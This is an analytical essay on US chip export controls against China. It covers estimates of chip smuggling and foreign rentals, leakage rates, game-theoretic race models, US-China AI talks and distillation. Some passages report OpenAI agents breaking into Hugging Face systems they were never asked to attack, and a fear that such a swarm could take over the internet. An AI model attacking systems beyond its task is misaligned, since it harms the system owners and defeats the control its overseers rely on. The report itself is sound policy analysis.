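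Most of these allegations are unproven, although one plea deal covers 1,776 H100s. Trade statistics provide some evidence independent of prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trading partners' figures can also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

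### How many chips get through

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China, and roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

Epoch reached its estimate of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sold and allowed for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave about 700,000.

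The first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling gets noticed. Epoch's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

Other researchers got similar results. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used CNAS's method for modelling the dealers. ChinaTalk also raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public, so one more big case could change all of these estimates.

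Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch, so a fixed budget buys only half to two-thirds as many. Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips if they broke down.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting than by smuggling, and until November 2026 renting appeared to be legal. Since October 2023, American rules had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rules didn't expressly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to a Chinese customer, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

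Large Chinese developers used this gap. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) adds that these companies were increasingly using Chinese chips to run the finished models. They also used the foreign data centres to serve customers outside China. China doesn't let them move private data out of the country, so they had to do any work adapting a model to a Chinese client's own data inside China.

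Nobody knows how much computing power China rents from cloud companies. ChinaTalk estimates about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than it attributes to domestic chips, smuggling or legal imports. It combined reports on known data centres with an allowance for undiscovered ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set much wider limits of 670,000 and 9 million. Her upper limit is all the computing power that cloud companies worldwide had available to rent, minus what American developers use. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

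ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems unconvincing for a single large data centre, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other during training and their distance from the engineers matters little. Carnegie's account of what Alibaba and ByteDance did also casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view. However, a company couldn't easily combine small amounts of rented capacity in many countries into one training run.

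Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required exporters to get a licence to supply any foreign data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The National Law Review calculates that the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 223 B300s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or face export restrictions. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The bureau, which runs the export controls, also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls its assertions about past arrangements "contestable".

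The new rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them were never exported. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. It favoured the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government control both kinds of rental. But it suspected that Chinese companies preferred to rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. If the rule moves some of the work to American data centres, the United States could at least monitor it and cut it off more easily.

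### What the leakage rates look like

Calculating a leakage rate for smuggling and renting requires knowing how much computing power the controls stopped China from buying. Nobody knows this, so any rate depends on an assumption about how much China would have bought without the controls.

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 460,000. If China would otherwise have bought a fifth of the total, or 4 million, the controls prevented it from legally buying about 3.5 million. The table combines Epoch's middle estimate for smuggling with ChinaTalk's for renting.

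| Share of world sales China would have bought | Purchases prevented | Leakage from smuggling | Leakage from renting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 43% | 67% | 110% |
| 15% | 2.5 million | 26% | 41% | 67% |
| 20% | 3.5 million | 19% | 29% | 48% |

The first row is hard to believe because it implies that Chinese companies obtained more computing power through expensive smuggling and foreign rentals than they would have bought without restrictions. Either they would have bought more than a tenth of the world's chips, or they would have rented some of this capacity anyway. They would surely have rented some, since Alibaba and ByteDance have foreign customers to serve, so the rental column is too high in every row if ChinaTalk's estimate of the total is right. The smuggling figures are also very uncertain. With a 20% share, Epoch's range alone allows for leakage from 8 to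 45%.

Smuggling during the few months in 2025 when Washington banned Nvidia's H20 is hard to attribute to the ban. Chinese companies had been buying H20s worth roughly 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips during the ban, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If the ban had caused all of those sales, leakage would have been nearly 100%. But Epoch's estimates imply that smugglers were already bringing in about 50,000 a quarter in late 2024, so the ban may have caused few of the sales during it.

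Even high leakage would mostly show that the controls are weak, not that they make China more dangerous. The developers who smuggle or rent chips are largely the same ones who would have bought them, for much the same work. The risk per unit is therefore about equal, so the break-even leakage rate is 100%. At 48% leakage, the controls would still have denied Chinese developers about half of the computing power they were stopped from buying.

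Rented chips may be less dangerous than chips sold openly, because the United States can cut off a foreign data centre's future supply but can't take back a chip already sold to a company in Shenzhen. Tencent's complaint about the new rule suggests that it does hurt Chinese companies.

Leakage could still do harm if, as Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, restrictions without a supervised alternative push users from channels that somebody can audit into hidden ones. This argument applies somewhat to rentals, which a cloud company could monitor, but less to smuggling, because selling chips openly to Chinese companies wouldn't let American officials inspect how they were used either.

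Secrecy does make mistakes more likely. ChinaTalk estimates that the total computing power available to China is between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. An American government deciding how long it could slow down and still stay ahead might badly misjudge its lead if it relied on the wrong end of that range. If chips were sold openly, company accounts would show much more about how much computing power China has.

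### The third-country rule and Huawei

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to ration AI chips across most of the world through its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with more lenient treatment for some countries. A customer could have received about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. The rule was partly meant to stop the smuggling and renting described above, but critics argued that countries unable to buy enough chips from Nvidia would turn to Huawei. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it in November 2026.

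The rule never came into effect, so Huawei's later foreign sales can't show whether the critics were right. Calculating a leakage rate would require figures for those sales and an estimate of how many happened because buyers lost access to Nvidia's chips. But Huawei's limited production does limit how much computing power it could have supplied.

If the rule had kept a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output from the rationed countries, they would have lost 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei was expected to make 880,000 that year. Exporting all of them would have replaced 38% of the lost supply and left China with none of Huawei's chips, while exporting a tenth would have replaced about 4%. By 2028, if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory, its entire output would replace only about a tenth of a similar cut in Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*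 predicts that even Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is weaker.

Even a small volume of exports, however, could support the critics' argument by leaving Huawei stronger than it would have been if Nvidia had sold freely. A government that builds its data centres around Huawei's chips and software may keep buying them for years, and Washington couldn't cut off the supply. Foreign customers would also help Huawei improve its products, as its captive customers in China already do. In the short run, though, exports would leave Chinese developers with fewer chips.

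Dropping the rule was meant to keep customers away from Huawei, but it probably also gave Chinese developers more Nvidia chips to rent. HeadTopics reports in *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* that data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore during the eighteen months before Washington replaced the rule, and that Chinese companies could rent them. Some of that construction would have happened anyway, since Southeast Asia's chip imports were already growing.

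The November 2026 rule brings back part of the rationing. Companies now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. In the first five countries, buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Local companies are not exempt, so if the critics are right, those companies should be among the first to order from Huawei.

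## When restricting one side makes a race more intense

Counting chips can show how much computing power a control keeps from a rival, but not whether the control makes either country more reckless. Game theorists have studied that second question with simplified models of technology races, and they disagree about whether holding back the side that is behind makes a race safer. They disagree because their models differ in a few assumptions, which can be compared with what the United States and China have done.

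### How a bigger lead can make the leader safer

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

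Building a working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can win only by lowering its own to just under s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower stops competing when s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which is when s is at most Δ/e. So Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it.

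Suppose the enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the race ends in disaster 75% of the time. If an export control then reduces the follower's capability by another 0.2, the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader raises its safety level to 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. The improvement comes entirely from the leader, which is under less pressure from the follower. Amodei's hope of using export controls to gain time for safety work depends on the same mechanism.

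Danger also rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about their capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance is 67% if every team knows every capability, because closely matched teams then learn that they are close. With five teams that know no capabilities, it is 80%.

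Secrecy doesn't always help, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This matters for chip controls because smuggling and foreign rentals make China's computing power harder to estimate. Racing probably adds to the problem because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, it tends to promote secrecy.

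### How a smaller setback can make the follower gamble

A follower in Armstrong's model never wins, so its recklessness does harm only by frightening the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied what happens when a follower has a real chance of winning.

Two states gain knowledge about a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period, they choose whether to use the technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can use the technology without risk. Below that level, a state that uses the most powerful version it can build is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that knows more can build an equally powerful version more safely. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is the level of enmity. A disaster is therefore always worse than losing, but only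 slightly worse when enmity is high.

Suppose enmity is 0.9 and a follower is one knowledge level behind. Each time it tries its best technology, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If the follower expects to lose anyway, winning would improve its result by 0.9, while a disaster would worsen it by only 0.1. The expected gain (0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027) is larger than the expected loss (0.11 × 0.1 = 0.011), so the follower takes the risk.

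If the follower caught up, it could build an equally powerful version with a 13% chance of winning and only a 1% chance of disaster. Assume the leader can do the same, and that each state has a 1% chance per period of reaching the next level. Under the model's rules, a race between two level states then ends in disaster about 7% of the time. With the follower one step behind, the figure is about 41%. An export control that held the follower back by that one step would have made the race roughly six times as dangerous. (The disaster risks of 11% and 1% come from an example by Stafford and colleagues, and the chances of winning are illustrative.)

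The follower waits instead of gambling if enmity is 0.5, because the expected gain falls to 0.015 and the expected loss rises to 0.055. It also waits if its best technology has only a 0.5% chance of winning, and the overall risk then drops back to about its level in an even race. A rival that is slightly behind can therefore be more dangerous than one that is level or far behind. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders might make such a race safer by helping the follower catch up or the leader get further ahead, but they warn against generalizing too far from this and think that reducing enmity may work better.

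The two examples give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about whether a follower can still win from behind by taking risks. Weakening a follower that can't win this way gives the leader room to take precautions. But if the follower can, and considers losing almost as bad as disaster, weakening it slightly removes its safer options and leaves only the reckless one.

There is some evidence that people behave like Stafford's follower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the option labelled "Unsafe". They also reacted to their opponent's last move. The result counts against the idea that a trailing competitor simply gives up, although a laboratory game leaves out nearly everything that constrains a government.

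### Rules that cover only one side

Safety rules change what a developer may do, whereas export controls change a rival's capability. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when safety rules help. In the model, teams either follow safety procedures or ignore them. A team that ignores them works *s* times as fast but risks a setback that destroys everything it has gained.

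Suppose carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the risk of a setback is 60%, and the prize for finishing is much larger than anything a team earns along the way. We can measure each team's winnings over a given period in units of the prize.

| | Other team careful | Other team careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful team wins | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless team wins | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two careful teams share the prize and get 0.5 each. A careless team facing a careful one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it gets 0.6 and the careful team gets 0. If both are careless, each gets 0.3. Each team does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.3. A rule that requires both to be careful would raise each to 0.5. If the rule binds only one team, that team's payoff falls from 0.3 to 0 and its rival's rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which is the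 loss of lead described in the displacement claim.

Even a rule that covers everyone helps only at some levels of risk. At this speed advantage, Han and colleagues find that regulation is useful when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of a setback keeps the teams careful without any rule. Below 33%, carelessness leaves everyone better off on average, so a rule would only take away the benefits of speed. When the prize is a long way off, careful teams mostly outcompete careless ones anyway. Applying this result therefore requires knowing both the risk and how far off the prize is, the two things AI researchers argue about most. The model also averages setbacks against the developers' gains, which doesn't suit a catastrophe that nobody recovers from.

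### Four parameters and four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that no journal has reviewed, examines whether two states would agree to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything. Most of the team works at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two members are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition.

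Each state either pauses or races, and if a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. The outcome depends on four parameters: the capability gap, how much better it is to win than to lose, the harm from losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. The preprint measures the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a harm of 4 is four times as large as that benefit.

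There are four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause out of self-interest. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues give formulas for the boundaries between these outcomes. If the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 in their units), widening the gap has the following effects:

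| Cost of losing control | No gap | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Subversion |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion | Subversion |
| 4 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

With a gap of 0.2, the follower has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause and a 38% chance if it races against a leader that has paused. It races if it rates the harm from a catastrophe at 3, but not if it rates it at 4. The same chip control could therefore lead to a mutual pause or a reckless challenger, depending on a small difference in what Beijing believes about the danger.

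In the row for a cost of 4, a moderate gap leads both states to pause, but a larger one leads the follower to race again. As the gap grows, the follower becomes less likely to win, and its AI becomes less likely to be the one that causes a catastrophe. The model includes no other downside to racing, so the follower races even when it has almost no chance of winning. A real government would have to pay to race and might well give up, which is a reason to distrust this part of the result.

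Aditya Sinha, in a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express, used the preprint to criticize Amodei's plan, which combines an American slowdown with tighter chip controls. He called it "a Subversion document" because the leader slows while the follower doesn't. He added that in the model, Subversion ends when the follower fears catastrophe more, not when its chip supply is cut. The preprint doesn't discuss chip supply, but its formulas support this point. The cost needed to make the follower pause rises from about 3.6 at a gap of 0.2 to about 4.1 at a gap of 0.4.

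Sinha also thought American politicians were making agreement harder by exaggerating how much the winner would gain. Trump had said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." In the model, that belief corresponds to a winner's advantage of 1, the maximum. If both states put it at 0.7 and the gap were 0.2, a cost of 3 would be enough to turn Subversion into Safe Harmony.

But fear of catastrophe may not deter anyone. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states choose when to deploy an advanced AI, and a catastrophe would hurt them all equally. That harm counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it doesn't affect a state's decision, however large it is. The model differs from the Leuven preprint in whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back. A state that thinks its rival will deploy something just as dangerous anyway sees no safety benefit in restraint.

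### The case that controls intensified the race with China

These models don't prove anything about the United States and China, but they help identify what to look for. China looks more like the follower that gambles than the one that gives up. It is about seven months behind, judging by public releases. Voice of America, the American government's broadcaster, reports in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that McGuire told a panel China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Enmity is also high on both sides.

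The main argument that controls made things worse is based on what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened. Washington withholds chips because it fears what the Chinese military could do with them. Beijing sees an attempt to keep China down and spends more on its own chips and models. American officials then cite that spending as proof that the controls were necessary, and each side can sincerely believe that it is only defending itself.

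The reaction to the slowdown proposals of September 2026 fits this account. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted experts who saw little difference between American executives who wanted to slow down and politicians who refused to, since both wanted to preserve American dominance. They had a point about the executives, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, was more restrained, warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for AI development open to everyone.

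A party newspaper picks its experts, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to think than of what its officials privately believe. If officials do believe it, an American slowdown would not set the example some people hope for, because they would treat it as a trick. But nothing in the article indicates that a Chinese developer or ministry sped up because of the proposals.

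China has also retaliated by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. The timing leaves little doubt that the ban was retaliation. In October 2025, less than two weeks after Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. The rare-earth licensing requirements of April 2025 had a different cause. They followed Trump's tariffs by two days, so the later shortages are partly a result of the trade war.

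Supplies had not returned to normal by the following autumn. After the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments were still working on American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

This retaliation is a harm caused by the controls, though its effect on the race is indirect. Withholding gallium doesn't itself make either country build AI faster or test it less, and it might even slow both down. But each government learns how the other can hurt it, which raises enmity, and higher enmity never lowers the risk in the models by Armstrong or Stafford.

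State funding would be more direct evidence. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third round came after the broad controls of October 2022 and was about as large as the first two combined. But it arrived on schedule, five years after the second, and would have reached about 300 billion yuan if it had grown by the same proportion as the second round did. By that crude measure, the controls might account for the remaining 44 billion, or about $6 billion. The first Trump administration had already cut off Huawei by the time of the second round, so some of the earlier growth may also have been a response to restrictions.

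### The case that the race would have happened anyway

China's ambitions in AI predate the American controls. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government had been pushing for domestic chips since 2014. The controls may still have sped up these efforts, but it is hard to argue that they started the race.

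Spending also suggests that the controls did not set off an all-out Chinese effort, which should have produced budgets close to America's. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence as an argument against an American moratorium. Roussel and colleagues put the investment behind that roadmap at more than $53 billion, but Nvidia made a larger profit in a single quarter of 2026. American companies also seem to be racing mainly against one another for customers, and that race has little to do with Chinese policy.

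The gap in spending may instead exist because Chinese companies wanted to spend far more but couldn't buy the chips. Low spending would then show that the controls slowed them down, but it would be little evidence of how badly they want to win. A developer can be both desperate and short of money, and in Stafford's model that is the dangerous combination, provided the developer still has a chance of winning.

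Further evidence is that the U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks while the controls remain in place, even though Chinese officials could have refused to talk until Washington lifted them.

### What has come of the US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI, Guo confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", especially for keeping advanced models away from non-state groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Before the summit, little had followed from the countries' 2024 agreement that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

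In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The countries also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both points as part of an eight-point consensus (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The two countries had separately agreed to extend their trade truce by two months.

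InfoCom noted that the White House had not yet said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

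In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he was about to travel to Shenzhen, where the governments planned to take the dialogue further during Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi. That month, Washington tightened its controls again by restricting the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

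So the controls haven't prevented the two governments from talking, but it's harder to say whether they have limited what the governments can agree on. McGuire thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He supports the controls, but a critic could read his remark as describing the damage they have done. A channel for reporting accidents is also about the easiest form of cooperation available, since neither country gives up any capability by using it.

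It could still matter more than its modest terms suggest. In the Leuven model, a follower stops racing once it fears catastrophe enough, and reports of real accidents at American laboratories might persuade Chinese officials more than warnings from an executive who wants to restrict their chips. Exchanging advice on testing is less certain to help. Stafford and colleagues found that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can increase the overall risk, because states start using versions they had avoided. This is less of a concern when states are so hostile to each other that they would use the dangerous versions anyway.

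### Telling a response from a race that was already under way

To show that controls intensified the race, a researcher would need evidence that Chinese behaviour departed from earlier plans, and that the controls explain the change better than commercial competition does. Total spending on AI is a poor measure because ChatGPT appeared only weeks after the October 2022 controls and gave companies everywhere a reason to spend more. Spending on the specific technologies Washington restricted would be a better measure. If Chinese spending on advanced memory and lithography jumped after each new control, while spending on unrestricted technologies followed its earlier trend, the controls would be the likely cause.

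Comparing companies could help too. The US government has put some Chinese AI developers on its Entity List and left others off. If the listed developers began to release models faster or test them for less time than similar unlisted ones, that would be evidence of the recklessness in Stafford's model. The comparison would have to start well before the listings, because the government doesn't choose companies at random. Higher spending alone wouldn't be enough, because a company can spend more on replacing Nvidia's chips and be as careful as before.

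The H200 episode has already been one test, and allowing the sales didn't weaken China's drive to make its own chips. Records of internal Chinese debates would be better evidence than any of this. If officials who wanted to rely on foreign chips lost the argument in late 2022 and cited the controls as the reason, that would prove the critics right. If those officials had already lost it in 2017, the controls would only have sped up what China had already decided to do.

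## What Chinese AI would do if the United States slowed down

Unlike chip controls, which restrict China, an American slowdown would restrict the developers who are ahead. The usual objection is that the United States would lose its lead. How much of it the country would lose depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American work, because those who rely on it would slow down too.

No government has tried slowing down AI development, so the forecasts rest on measurements of the gap between American and Chinese frontier models, and on much less certain estimates of what Chinese developers gain by copying.

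### From the pause letter to the pacing essays

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. At a Senate hearing on military AI that April, witnesses argued against a pause because they expected America's adversaries to carry on.

In September 2026, Amodei still thought the proposal had "made little sense". He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody could have used the extra time well in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their dangers then, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that even another year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce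 the risk.

He gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, then companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

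The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call for an AI slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, but Trump called it "a hoax". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he thought the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. His main argument, reported in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, was that China would benefit most if the United States slowed down. The same article adds that Vice President JD Vance was more measured and acknowledged that AI carries risks.

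David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer competitors. He told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down without asking anyone's permission. That reply ignores Amodei's stated reason for wanting coordination, which is that a company that slows down alone falls behind the others. Sacks had put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out that he had also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Those positions are hard to reconcile unless the chips don't matter much. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the contest with China to ask for less regulation and more military work. None of this makes the argument about China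 false, and Amodei's company also has commercial interests.

In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace progress at the frontier. His proposal is therefore milder than the 2023 letter's. A follower that keeps moving will pass a leader that stops for long enough, but to pass one that only slows down, it must be moving faster than the leader.

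### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average of gaps that ranged from four to 14 months. DeepSeek put itself "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models in the technical paper for V4, its April 2026 model, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) notes. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

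Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones depend heavily on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* adds that an American government study found a gap similar to the larger figure. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese laboratories train their models towards the public tests, possibly without meaning to. If so, the United States has a longer lead than the usual figures suggest.

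Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. But that lead is measured in scores, which don't convert into months at a fixed rate. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on an average of many tests, which corresponded to a lead of about four months.

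These figures all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A government planning a slowdown needs to know the forward-looking gap but can only forecast it, because it depends on the chips, talent and help from abroad that the follower will have in the meantime.

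### What Chinese laboratories copy

Distillation has become more useful as American training methods have come to need more computing power. American firms now use over half of their computing resources on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as a hard maths problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Finding a successful approach takes a lot of computing power, but a follower can skip much of that search through distillation, which means training on the answers of the leader's model.

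DeepSeek has shown how well this can work. It trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a popular maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

The American companies say that Chinese firms do this to their models on an enormous scale. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba.

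However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each firm gained. ChinaTalk attributes about 13 million of the first 16 million to MiniMax, yet in April McGuire named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as the makers of China's strongest models. Either MiniMax copied the most without benefiting the most, or Anthropic missed much of the other firms' copying. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but calls the impact of the campaigns in Anthropic's first report "very mixed".

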